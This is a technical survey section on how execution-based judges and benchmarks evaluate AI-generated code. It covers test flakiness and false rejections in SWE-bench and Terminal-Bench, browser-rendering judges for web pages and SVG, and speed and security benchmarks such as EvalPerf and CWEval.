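False rejections remain the main problem. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, although just 7 of 189 solutions had no verdict. The checks correctly failed 97% of the runs where the agent did nothing. The SWE-bench result probably understates the problem, because the only correct patch Zhang and colleagues tested for each task was the developers' own. They didn't test whether the checks would accept a different valid fix, which the Django and Matplotlib checks failed to do.

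### Official tests have the same fault

Developers also write tests that reject valid work. SWE-bench Verified exists because of this problem. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from those that passed the review.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks still had serious faults in the tests or the description.

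In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, one task was to make pylint, a Python code checker, show type hints in diagrams. The developers' patch added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch without a function of that name fails before any test runs, even if it solves the issue.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention. One patch to SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

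These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed. They do imply that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have serious faults. The results in the previous section therefore count some correct patches as incorrect.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then found similar faults in it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by agents and a researcher classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, while software engineers, five per task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The audit found tests that are too strict, tests that let incomplete fixes pass, and descriptions that omit or contradict what the tests require.

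OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one change, not to define every acceptable solution. A model that writes a check with its own solution in mind can likewise reject other valid solutions.

Zhang and colleagues, in contrast, found that official tests are more often too lenient than too strict. In one experiment, they took the reference patches in DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written tests, and removed one block of changes at a time. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI started from tasks that models failed, which tends to reveal strict tests, while Zhang and colleagues damaged correct solutions, which tends to reveal lenient ones.

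### The same program, a different verdict

A test can also give different results for the same program. The table lists common reasons a correct program may fail only some of the time or only on some machines.

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A test waits one second for a job that takes longer on a busy machine | Wait until the job finishes, with a generous limit |
| Concurrency | Two tests write to the same temporary file at once | Give each test its own folder |
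| Randomness | A test requires a shuffle to change the order of three items, but one shuffle in six leaves it unchanged | Fix the random seed, or check only that no item is lost |
| Network | A test downloads a file from a site that is down | Use a saved copy |
| Versions | A new release of a library changes an error message | Install the exact versions the project was tested with |
| Memory | A program briefly exceeds the limit and the system stops it | Allow some headroom |

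A test's verdict can even depend on the date. Scale AI removed some tests because they required the year to be 2025, according to its *SWE-Bench Pro* page.

Yin and colleagues found several such problems when they screened the official tests for VerifierBench. They removed 45 of the 267 tasks they started with, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those 37, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Test programs often skip a test when something it needs is missing, so a solution could pass without being tested. In another task, a browser that failed to start counted as evidence that a web page was safe. In the last, the official tests passed the same solution in some runs and failed it in others. That task concerns the cross-entropy method, which relies on random sampling, but Yin and colleagues do not say whether the sampling caused the changing verdicts.

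Other researchers have also excluded tasks for similar reasons. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Typical causes are dependencies that conflict with the repository version and tests that need network access. When Zhang and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solutions failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks, and 10 more tasks produced no verdict.

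*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and notes that environments change when their outside dependencies do. Fixing the faults raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking. A faulty test can therefore distort scores badly but have little effect on a comparison between agents, as long as it affects them all about equally.

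### How much memory and time can matter

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how the machine running an eval affects scores. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest resources, which is sometimes more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

Each task specifies how much memory it needs. According to a summary by ZenML, a maker of machine-learning tools, Anthropic's system used that figure as both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit. A brief spike above it can then end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, another summary of the study, advises caution about score differences below 3 points unless the set-ups are known.

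Only part of the 6-point gap comes from the final tests. The agents also ran code while they worked, so a lack of memory could have kept them from finding a solution. A judge that runs code faces the same limits and may mistake a run the system stopped for a fault in the candidate program.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has new limits, set with Anthropic's method. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors.

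### What reruns can fix

Small random failures add up, just as wrong tests do. If each of 30 tests fails at random 2% of the time, a correct program passes all of them with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so a judge that requires every test to pass would reject almost half of correct programs. It would reject fewer than 5% only if each test failed at random no more than about once in 600 runs.

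Rerunning failed tests helps a lot if the failures are independent. If the judge reruns each failed test once and accepts a pass, a test counts as failed only when it fails twice, which has a probability of 0.02² = 0.0004. A correct program then passes all 30 tests 98.8% of the time. But if the cause is a missing library or a blocked network connection, the test will fail every time, and reruns will make the wrong verdict look more reliable.

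Random failures can also cause false acceptances. A test that is unrelated to the issue but fails at random 2% of the time has about a 2% chance of failing on the original code and passing with the patch. With ten such tests, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. The judge should therefore run a reproducing test several times on the original code and confirm that it fails every time.

### What reruns can hide

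A failure that comes and goes may be a real bug. Suppose a booking service checks whether a seat is free and then sells it. If two requests arrive at nearly the same moment, both can find the last seat free, and the service will sell it twice. This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order.

Suppose a test triggers the double booking in 5% of runs. A judge that runs the test once has a 1 in 20 chance of catching the bug. If the judge reruns each failure up to twice and accepts any pass, to avoid rejecting correct programs over random failures, it will reject this program only after three failures in a row, a chance of 1 in 8,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the judge would need to run the test 59 times.

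The judge should therefore keep the record of every failure, even when a later run passes. If the log shows a double booking and the test used the program correctly, the program is wrong, because no legal order of requests should sell one seat twice. A lost network connection doesn't show whether the program is correct.

When the log is unclear, the judge can run the same test many times on both the candidate and another program, such as the code before the patch. Suppose the candidate fails 5 of 100 runs and the original code fails none of 100. If both were equally likely to fail, all five failures would come from the candidate only about 3% of the time, so the patch is probably responsible. If both programs instead fail about equally often, the cause is more likely to be the test, the sandbox or an older bug.

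### Fixed environments and an undecided verdict

A judge can prevent many random failures by fixing all library versions, the clock, the random seed and the memory limit in advance, and by replacing network access with saved responses. This makes a verdict repeatable, though not necessarily right. With a fixed seed, for example, a test always follows the same random path, so it will miss a bug that appears only on another. The judge can use several fixed seeds and record which one caused a failure.

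Some results will still be unclear, so the judge needs a third verdict, "undecided". It should return "fail" only when it can attribute a failure to the program, and "pass" only when the tests have run and passed. It should return "undecided", and give the reason, if the results vary without explanation, the sandbox stops the run, or the tests are skipped.

Current benchmarks discourage checks from returning "undecided". VerifierBench gives no credit for a missing verdict, and κ* counts it as an error, so a check that guesses scores higher on average than one that returns "undecided". The rule is reasonable, because without it a check could avoid every difficult case. A benchmark could instead report how often a judge decides and how often those decisions are right, as the results for Just-tri-it and CASCADE do in part.

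In training, a system can leave out undecided programs to avoid rewarding or penalising the model for a sandbox fault. In best-of-N selection, it can choose a program with a confirmed pass and rerun the undecided ones only if no program has passed. A developer with an undecided verdict can use the log to decide whether to repair the test, the environment or the program.

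## Rendering web pages and graphics before judging them: ArtifactsBench and WebDevJudge

Web page code determines what a user sees and what happens when they click, so an execution-based judge has to open the page in a browser and use it.

It is hard to tell from source code how a web page or graphic will look and behave. A button's position depends on the HTML that defines it, on style rules that may override each other, and on the fonts and window size. A script can change all of this after the page has loaded, and an invisible element on top of the button can intercept every click. Code without syntax errors can still produce a blank picture, and *SVGauge* (2025), a study of generated drawings, records how often such code renders as a completely white image.

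The button in this sign-up form looks right but does nothing:

```html
<form id="signup">
  <input type="email" placeholder="Your email">
  <button type="button">Subscribe</button>
  <p id="message"></p>
</form>
<script>
  document.querySelector("#signup").addEventListener("submit", (event) => {
    event.preventDefault();
    document.querySelector("#message").textContent = "Thank you!";
  });
</script>
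```

The script waits for the browser to submit the form, then shows "Thank you!". But a button of type `button` doesn't submit a form. The button and the script each look normal, so a judge that only reads the code can easily miss the mismatch.

### From source code to evidence

A rendering pipeline usually has six steps.

1. A script installs the project's packages and compiles it. A single HTML file can skip this step.
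2. A local web server in the sandbox makes the page available.
3. A headless browser, which runs without a visible window, opens the page at a fixed size and records errors and network requests.
4. The browser takes a screenshot once the page has loaded, and more at set moments to capture animations.
5. A script or an agent clicks, types and scrolls, with a screenshot before and after each action.
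6. A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, receives the user's request, the code, the images, the logs and a checklist, and gives a verdict.

For the sign-up form, the evidence would be as follows.

| Evidence | What it contains | Does it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | a script that waits for `submit`, and a button that never submits | only if the judge connects the two |
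| Screenshot after loading | a normal form | no |
| Error log | nothing, because no code has failed | no |
| Screenshots before and after a click | no message in either | partly, since the click may have missed |
| Record of page events | the click reached the button, but no text changed | yes |

*OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, adds this last kind of evidence because a screenshot may not show whether a click selected the intended element. After each click, its browser reports which element was at that position and whether the address or the number of open tabs changed.

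The judge also has to choose the right action. If an agent types an address and presses Enter, "Thank you!" appears, because browsers let Enter submit a form with a single text field. The agent would then accept the form without testing the button.

### ArtifactsBench

*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,825 tasks built at Tencent, including games, web applications, simulations and drawings. A script opens each generated program in headless Chromium and takes screenshots before, during and after a scripted interaction. A multimodal judge receives these three images, the task, the model's full answer and a checklist.

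A language model drafts each checklist, and people revise it. Five of the ten items concern how the page looks and responds, five concern the code, and each is worth up to 10 points. The example for an online chess game covers special moves such as castling. It also deducts points for redundant features and requires a response to each click within 100 milliseconds, a delay that three still images cannot show.

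To test the judge, the researchers had several front-end engineers score six models' answers to 280 of the tasks without seeing the judge's scores. The six answers to each task form 15 pairs, and the researchers measured how often the judge and the engineers ranked each pair in the same order. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the judge saw | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
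| Answer with code, no images | 79.1% |
| Several screenshots, no code | 74.9% |
| Answer with code and one screenshot | 87.1% |
| Answer with code and several screenshots | 91.0% |

Code and images clearly complement each other for this judge. Whether they do for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, is less clear. It reached 71.3% agreement with several screenshots, but Zhang, Li and colleagues give two different figures for its agreement without images, 72.4% and 61.8%.

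### What agreement between rankings shows

*ArtifactsBench* also compares its ranking of models with WebDev Arena, a public site where users request a web page, see the results of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If aᵢ and bᵢ are model i's places in the two rankings, a common measure of their agreement is

1 − Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ| / M,

where M is the largest value the sum can take. Zhang, Li and colleagues report 94.4% on a measure of this kind, compared with 69.4% for an earlier benchmark, WebBench. With twelve models, for example, M is 72, and 94.4% would mean that the sum is 4, as when two pairs of neighbours swap places. Two random rankings would agree by about 34%.

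This is strong evidence that the benchmark ranks models much as the public does, but it is little evidence that any single verdict is correct. Suppose model A makes the better page on 60% of tasks, and the judge picks the better page 70% of the time. The judge then prefers A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of tasks. If the judge's errors are independent, A has a more than 99.9% chance of ranking first over 1,825 tasks, even though 30% of the verdicts are wrong. A judge that never clicks anything could also rank models correctly if the models with better-looking pages also have fewer broken buttons.

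*JoyFrontBench* (2026) compared its automated judge with human reviewers on individual pass-or-fail criteria. The judge agreed with them on 83.5% of 726 criteria for 30 front-end problems, or about 24 per problem. If the errors were independent, the judge would agree with them on all 24 only about 1% of the time. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs the individual verdicts to be right, even if the average score is accurate.

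### WebDevJudge

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested judges on individual pairs of pages. They started with 10,501 requests from WebDev Arena, each with two pages and a user's vote. They removed duplicates, unclear requests, requests that involved little interaction and pages that failed to load, then sampled 700 of the rest. After further checks, 654 pairs remained.

The public votes were unreliable labels. When two experts reviewed 100 pairs, they agreed with each other on 65% and with the original votes on only 53%. Many disagreements were about whether a pair was a tie. Without ties, agreement was 91% between the experts and 77% with the votes.

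Li and colleagues therefore gave the experts a checklist for each request. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the checklists, each with about 30 yes-or-no tests of the page's purpose, visible elements and interactive behaviour. Agreement between experts rose to about 90%. The experts used the live pages and were told that working functions should normally come before looks.

The next table shows how often judges that compared two pages directly agreed with the experts' final labels.

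| Judge | First screenshot only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

Human evaluators reached 84.6% agreement. Ties account for much of the gap. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 83.5% of the pairs with a clear winner, which implies that it correctly labelled only about five of the 109 ties.

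Adding a screenshot to the code gained at most 2.6 points in *WebDevJudge*, compared with 8 points in *ArtifactsBench*. Part of the difference is probably because the experts emphasized working functions, and the first view of a page shows little about what works. These models are also more than a year old.

### Checklists and overall scores

A checklist helps most when the judge sees one page at a time. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it made little difference when the judge compared two pages directly. But when GPT-4o scored each page separately, its agreement on pairs with a clear winner rose from 64% with five-point scales to 75% with yes-or-no tests. *WebVR* (2026), a benchmark for recreating web pages from videos, also found that judges without a checklist gave inflated scores that hardly distinguished good pages from poor ones.

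*Cookie-Bench* (2026) argues for a single overall score on each aspect of quality, because a checklist score adds up the items regardless of how serious each failure is. Li and colleagues' checklists give the page's purpose a weight of 1, its visible elements 3 and its interactive behaviour 2. A sign-up form that fails one of ten interactive tests and passes everything else therefore scores (1 + 3 + 2 × 0.9) / 6, or 97%, even if the failed test checks the only thing the page was for. The judge needs to mark some items as essential, as it does when scoring by the fraction of tests passed.

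### Missed equivalents and misjudged features

Judges often read a requirement too literally. One checklist in *WebDevJudge* required a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", and the page had one labelled "Presentation". The instructions said to accept equivalent features, and the human evaluator accepted this one, but a language model that read the code and an agent that used the page both rejected it. A test that accepts only the developers' function name has the same fault.

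Li and colleagues also measured how well judges can tell whether a feature works. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 502 small tasks, such as editing a question on a page, and the researchers tried each one by hand. The feature worked in 279 tasks and failed in 223. In 36% of the failures, the element was there but did nothing, like the Subscribe button. The error rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

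| Judge | Evidence | Working features rejected | Broken features accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | source code | 10% | 43% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | live page | 30% | 19% |

GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5 were both right on 75% of tasks, but they made errors for different reasons. GPT-4.1 found code that seemed to implement a feature and counted the feature as working. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent from ByteDance that operates a computer by looking at the screen, sometimes failed to complete an action and judged the page to be at fault. In one case, it missed a "regenerate" button that was visible in the screenshot.

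Li and colleagues combined the two judges by accepting an interactive feature if either judge accepted it. This raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts on whole pages from 65.0% to 66.2%. The rule corrects many false rejections, but if the agent clicks the dead Subscribe button and correctly reports a fault, the button still passes if the other judge misreads the code and accepts it. If the two judges' errors were independent and occurred at the rates above, the combination would reject only 3% of working features but accept 54% of broken ones.

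### Whether operating the page helps

In the main experiment, the agent did no better than judges that did not interact with the page. It followed the checklist on each page separately and agreed with the experts on 60.6% of pairs. GPT-4.1 reached 60.9% when it also scored the pages separately, and 70.3% when it compared them. Li and colleagues attribute the agent's result to accumulated errors, in which a vague plan leads to the wrong action and the agent may then misread the outcome.

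Newer agents do somewhat better. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna took up to 30 actions on each page, and a separate judge received a record of them. On 6,858 pairs with a user's vote, Gemini 3 Flash predicted the vote 65.6% of the time from code, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with the record. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge, the record did not improve its predictions significantly. Public votes are noisy labels, so even a very good judge might not score much higher. Li and colleagues' experts matched such votes on only 77% of pairs without ties.

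The benefit is clearer when the judge has to decide whether something works. Chi and colleagues collected 412 requirements for generated games, such as the player being able to stand on a platform. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 71.1% of the broken requirements when it could play the game and 63.0% when it could only inspect the code. For working requirements, the figures were 92.1% and 91.0%. Interaction therefore mainly helps a judge find faults. But most of the requirements came from players' complaints, so the set favours faults that show up in play.

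The judge could also mark a requirement as unverifiable, a form of the "undecided" verdict. This verdict is right when an agent can't find a button or doesn't know that a menu opens only on hover.

### Animation timing and other browsers

A judge can also miss something because the screenshot is taken at the wrong moment. If "Thank you!" disappears after one second and the browser takes its screenshot after two, a working form looks broken. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use desktop software, found that a judge relying on screenshots made false rejections when the right state appeared only briefly, and false acceptances when another window hid the actual state.

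Games are even harder because they keep running while the agent decides what to do. Chi and colleagues replaced the game's clock with one they control, so the game pauses between actions and an ordinary action moves it forward by half a second. The agent's slow reasoning then can't make the player lose, but the judge also can't tell whether the game is too fast for a person.

*ArtifactsBench* and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* both use Chromium at one window size. Firefox and Safari draw pages with different engines, and phones have much narrower screens. A button visible in the judge's window may be off the screen in another browser or on a phone, so a pass applies only to the browser and size tested. Repeating the main actions in a second browser and a narrow window would catch many of these faults with a moderate amount of extra work.

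### Attractive pages that don't work

*WebRISE* (2026) shows how much a page's appearance can differ from how well it works. It describes each of 442 tasks as a set of states and the changes between them. For each change, an agent starts from the right state and performs the action, while the browser records what happens in the DOM, its internal tree of page elements. The page passes only if both this record and the screenshots before and after show the required result. The DOM record also captures brief signs, such as a loading message, that a later screenshot would miss.

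When the tasks were written in Markdown, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made only 15.5% of the required changes correctly, but its pages scored 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality. GPT-5.4 made 60.5% of the changes correctly, and its pages scored 79.8. A judge that relied on appearance would wrongly rank Qwen3.6-35B-A3B above GPT-5.4.

In one failure, a user unticks the only item in a shopping cart. The tick disappears, so a test that checked only the tick box would pass, but the total price stays the same and the checkout button stays active.

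WebRISE also tests its method on 25 faults of this kind, planted in working pages. The method is designed to find such faults but detected only 16. A simpler method, which checks the expected result of each action, detected 8 if anything short of a clear "yes" counted as a detection, and 1 if only a clear "no" did.

### Judging drawings from their renderings

SVG is a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes, so a judge can render it like other code. *SVG-Score* (2026) compares judges of generated SVG pictures with human ratings. Its judge had a rank correlation with people of 0.68 before it was trained on human ratings and 0.75 afterwards, where 1 would mean the same order. When two pictures had the same caption, the trained judge put them in the same order as people did 80% of the time. VectorGym, a competing judge trained on SVG tasks, reached only 0.65, below four general-purpose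 models, which suggests that skill with SVG code doesn't make a model a good judge of the picture.

*SVGEval* (2026) found that multimodal models judge a picture's subject and beauty fairly well but struggle with geometry and layout. They might recognise a bicycle without noticing that a wheel is detached from the frame. A checklist can direct the judge to such details. In *RULER* (2026), checklist scores for pictures from 300 prompts correlated with human ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a general measure of beauty and 0.55 for CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text.

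### Rendered pages as a training reward

When a rendered page supplies the reward in training, the formula determines how much a broken page can earn. *WebVibe* (2026) uses

R = g · (0.5F + 0.5V),

where g is 1 if the page renders without errors and 0 otherwise, F is the fraction of functional checks that pass, and V is the average visual similarity to a set of reference states. A state that the page never reaches counts as 0 in V. Suppose the sign-up form has one functional check and two reference states, the empty form and the thank-you message. The faulty form has F = 0 and V = 0.5, so it earns 0.25.

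The reward in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such a page more credit. For each action, it weights visual stability at 0.40, clear feedback at 0.25, whether the action reached its target at 0.25 and progress on the task at 0.10. A click on the dead Subscribe button can earn 0.65 even though nothing happens, because the page stays stable and the click reaches its target.

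Chi and colleagues compared two reward models by using each to train a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters to write web pages. One reward model received only the code, and the other received only a record of someone using the page. To save money, they replaced the agent that would have used the pages during training with a program that chose buttons and text boxes at random. The tasks included no games.

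Training with the interaction reward lowered the share of pages that failed to build from 18.7% to 11.5% and led the model to write 35.7% less code. Reward models that read code tend to favour long programs, while someone using the page never sees how long the code is. Among pages that loaded, quality was about the same with either reward. An automated judge preferred the interaction-trained model's pages over the original model's by 6.7 percentage points, but Chi and colleagues did not have people check this result.

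For drawings, a judge can also render the unfinished program after every command. *IR4RL* (2026) rewards each command by how much it increases the picture's similarity to a target image. Suppose a blank canvas has a similarity of 0.2, adding a house raises it to 0.7, and painting a sky over the house lowers it to 0.3. The house command gets a reward of 0.5 and the sky command gets −0.4, so the model can learn which command made the picture worse. A reward based only on the final image would give both commands the same low reward.

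## Judging speed and security by running the code: EvalPerf, CWEval and BaxBench

A program can pass every functional test and still be too slow to use or easy to attack, because functional tests mostly use small, ordinary inputs. Speed faults appear on large inputs, and security faults appear on inputs chosen to cause harm.

Suppose a function must report whether a list contains a repeated value. One program compares every pair of items, while another sorts the list and compares neighbours. With 1,000 different items, the first makes about 500,000 comparisons and the second takes roughly 10,000 steps. At a billion steps per second, both finish in under a millisecond, so tests that stop at 1,000 items don't reveal the difference. With a million different items, the first makes about 500 billion comparisons and needs more than eight minutes, while the second still finishes in a fraction of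 a second.

### Finding an input that takes long

A long list is not enough, because the program that compares pairs stops after one comparison if the first two items are equal. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, a function that checks whether a number is prime. The function usually stops early even on a huge number, since half of all whole numbers are even and many others have a small divisor. The inputs that take long are large primes.

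The EvalPerf benchmark uses a language model to write an input generator for each task. Given a known correct solution, the model works out which inputs would make that solution run longest and writes a Python function that returns such an input at any requested scale. EvalPerf starts at a small scale and doubles it until one of the correct solutions reaches a limit of 20 seconds or 16 GB of memory.

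Liu and colleagues started with 342 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ that each had at least ten correct solutions. They kept a task only if every solution executed more than 10,000 instructions, about as many as it takes to print "hello world", and the solutions formed at least four groups of clearly different speed. 25 tasks qualified with the most demanding inputs from the existing tests, compared with 121 with the new inputs, so the existing tests had not revealed most of the differences in speed.

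One advantage of speed tests is that the judge needs no expected output, only a legal input and a time limit. Contest problems state a limit, and ARBITER used one to reject the program that counted cows. Ordinary specifications rarely state one, so the judge may need a second program to show that a faster solution exists.

EvalPerf's generators also need a known correct solution, which a new task lacks. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) used EvalPerf's method for comparison on problems without a standard solution, substituting either the slowest available solution or a random one.

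### Noise, warm-up and hardware

A program's measured running time also depends on the machine. Other processes compete for the processor, and timings are especially noisy on shared cloud machines. Even when Liu and colleagues ran each solution five times on an otherwise idle desktop, the times of short runs varied proportionally more than those of long ones.

EvalPerf counts instructions with a counter built into the processor. The count varies by at most a few hundred between runs, while most of the benchmark's computations use billions of instructions. But the count doesn't always match how long a user waits. A program that jumps around in memory can take much longer than one that reads it in order, even if both execute the same number of instructions, and a program executes hardly any instructions while it waits for a database. The judge has to measure time for such programs.

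The first runs can be slower than later ones because Java and JavaScript systems compile frequently used code while the program is running, and the operating system keeps recently read files in memory. The judge should discard these warm-up runs if the program is a server that will run for weeks, but should use the first run if users start the program afresh each time, as with a command-line tool.

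Small differences take many runs to detect. If the times of both programs have a standard deviation of 10% of their mean, it takes 32 runs of each program for a 5% difference between their averages to equal two standard errors. The judge should alternate between the programs on the same machine, so that other work running on it slows both. A single run of each can distinguish eight minutes from a fraction of a second, so a larger input often helps more than extra runs.

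### A score based on other programs

An average speed-up can make a model look faster even when its code is slower on almost every task. In an example from Liu and colleagues, model A's code is half as fast as model B's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one. The average is (99 × 0.5 + 100) / 100 = 1.495, which makes A look about 50% faster.

EvalPerf instead compares each program with reference solutions. It sorts the correct solutions for a task from slow to fast, divides them into groups and keeps the slowest member of each. If tᵢ is the instruction count of group i's slowest member and rᵢ is the share of all solutions in groups 1 to i, a new program with count t scores

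the largest rᵢ for which tᵢ > t, or 0 if there is none.

Suppose four groups contain 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the solutions, from slow to fast. A program that beats the slowest member of the third group but not the slowest member of the fourth scores 50 + 30 + 15 = 95%. A second version of the score counts every group equally, so the same program gets 3/4, or 75%. The first version can be high just because most of the reference solutions are slow. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, scored 88.5% on the first and 76.3% on the second.

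These scores hardly depended on the hardware. When prompted to write fast code, GPT-4 Turbo scored between 89.9% and 90.7% on four machines, from a desktop to a 48-core server. The reference solutions run on the same machine as the candidate, so differences between machines largely cancel out. Asking for fast code did not consistently make the models' code faster and often made it less correct. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks are single functions.

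*GSO* (2025) tests whether agents can speed up existing projects. Each task contains a snapshot of the code, a script that builds it, and tests that measure running time and correctness. The target is the speed a human developer achieved in a real change to the project. This solves the problem of choosing a limit, because the developer's change proves that the target is attainable, though faster code may be possible.

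### Slow positives in training

*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a correct but inefficient program that passes its tests a "slow positive". If the tests for repeated values use only short lists, the program that compares pairs earns the same full reward as the faster program that sorts, so training does not favor the faster one.

Themis starts with TACO, a collection of contest problems in which about 40% of problems have five tests or fewer. For each problem, a language model writes two programs. One checks whether an input obeys the stated limits, and the other generates ordinary, boundary and complex inputs. A known solution supplies the expected outputs. Themis then reduces each suite to about 20 tests that still catch faulty programs. The faulty programs come from models of different sizes imitating programmers of different skill, who might choose algorithms of different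 speed. Themis also keeps the longest inputs, which are the most likely to expose a slow program.

With DeepSeek-R1 as the test writer, the full suites caught 95.6% of faulty programs and the reduced suites 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for TACO's own tests. The 94.7% figure may be somewhat too high, because the faulty programs came from the same method that Themis uses to choose which tests to keep.

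The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems that four models with 7 billion parameters solved before and after reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Before training | Trained with TACO's tests | Trained with Themis's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 13.6 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 11.9 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | 15.9 | 18.7 | 20.1 |

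The new tests did better every time, but only by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Weak tests made a bigger difference in another experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct on 10,000 random problems from KodCode. The LiveCodeBench score rose only from 15.9 to 16.4, and the average over three benchmarks fell from 57.2 to 56.7. According to Ye and colleagues, so many incorrect programs passed the tests that nearly every reward was soon 1, leaving the model little to learn from.

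Removing easy problems and those with few tests raised the LiveCodeBench score to 17.5, and adding Themis's tests raised it to 19.4. The last step is the best evidence that stronger tests help, because the earlier one also changed the problems' difficulty. None of these experiments separates the effect of slow programs from that of incorrect ones. Ye and colleagues argue that slow positives harm training, which is plausible, but they don't measure it.

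### When slowness becomes a security fault

If a program is slow only on rare inputs, ordinary users may never notice, but an attacker can send those inputs deliberately to keep a server busy. De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) compared 32 models in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* and found that the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had become worse at avoiding this weakness. On one task, earlier models used a plain text search, while the newer ones treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a flexible pattern that can take extremely long to match. The new code works on ordinary searches, so it passes functional tests.

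### Scanners and attacks

A scanner looks for weaknesses by reading the code. It needs no sandbox and can cover parts of a program that no test reaches, but it only finds patterns that someone has written a rule for. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily such a rule fails. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, has a rule for programs that check web addresses carelessly. CodeQL caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

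De Moura and colleagues cite an earlier study of code by GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people inspecting the same samples found it in 74%. A judge that relied on CodeQL would have accepted most of the insecure programs.

A security test runs the program on a hostile input and checks whether the attack succeeds, regardless of how the code is written. The sign of success depends on the attack. If the attack exhausts resources, the program fails to finish in time. If it causes a memory fault, a sanitizer reports the fault, as in fuzzing. If it targets a database, the test checks whether data that should have stayed the same has changed.

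### CWEval tests function and security together

CWEval has 119 small tasks in five languages, covering 31 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The tasks involve risky operations, such as opening a file that a user has named, but their descriptions never include an instruction to write secure code. CWEval runs both functional and security tests on every program.

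Each task also comes with two kinds of reference solution. One passes all the tests, which proves that a secure solution can pass them. The other passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test, which proves that the tests can detect the weakness. The tests could still reject some other secure program, but many model-written checks in VerifierBench would have failed even this simple comparison.

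Function and security should be tested on the same program, because a program that does nothing is secure. When researchers measured them on separate benchmarks, SafeCoder, a method for training models to write secure code, appeared to make CodeLlama-7B much safer with no loss of function. On CWEval, SafeCoder reduced the share of programs that worked from 31% to 15%, and the share that both worked and were secure from 14% to 7%. Among working programs, the secure share barely changed, from 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-related code.

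In the original experiments, 81% of GPT-4o's programs worked, but only 50% of all its programs were both working and secure, so 38% of the working ones were insecure. De Moura and colleagues have since repeated the test with newer models, using 100 programs per task. Among the latest flagship models, the share of all programs that work but are insecure ranges from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

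For Google's models, that share has hardly changed from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 31%. But 94% of the newer model's programs worked, compared with 69% of the older one's, so the share of working programs that were insecure fell from 45% to 30%.

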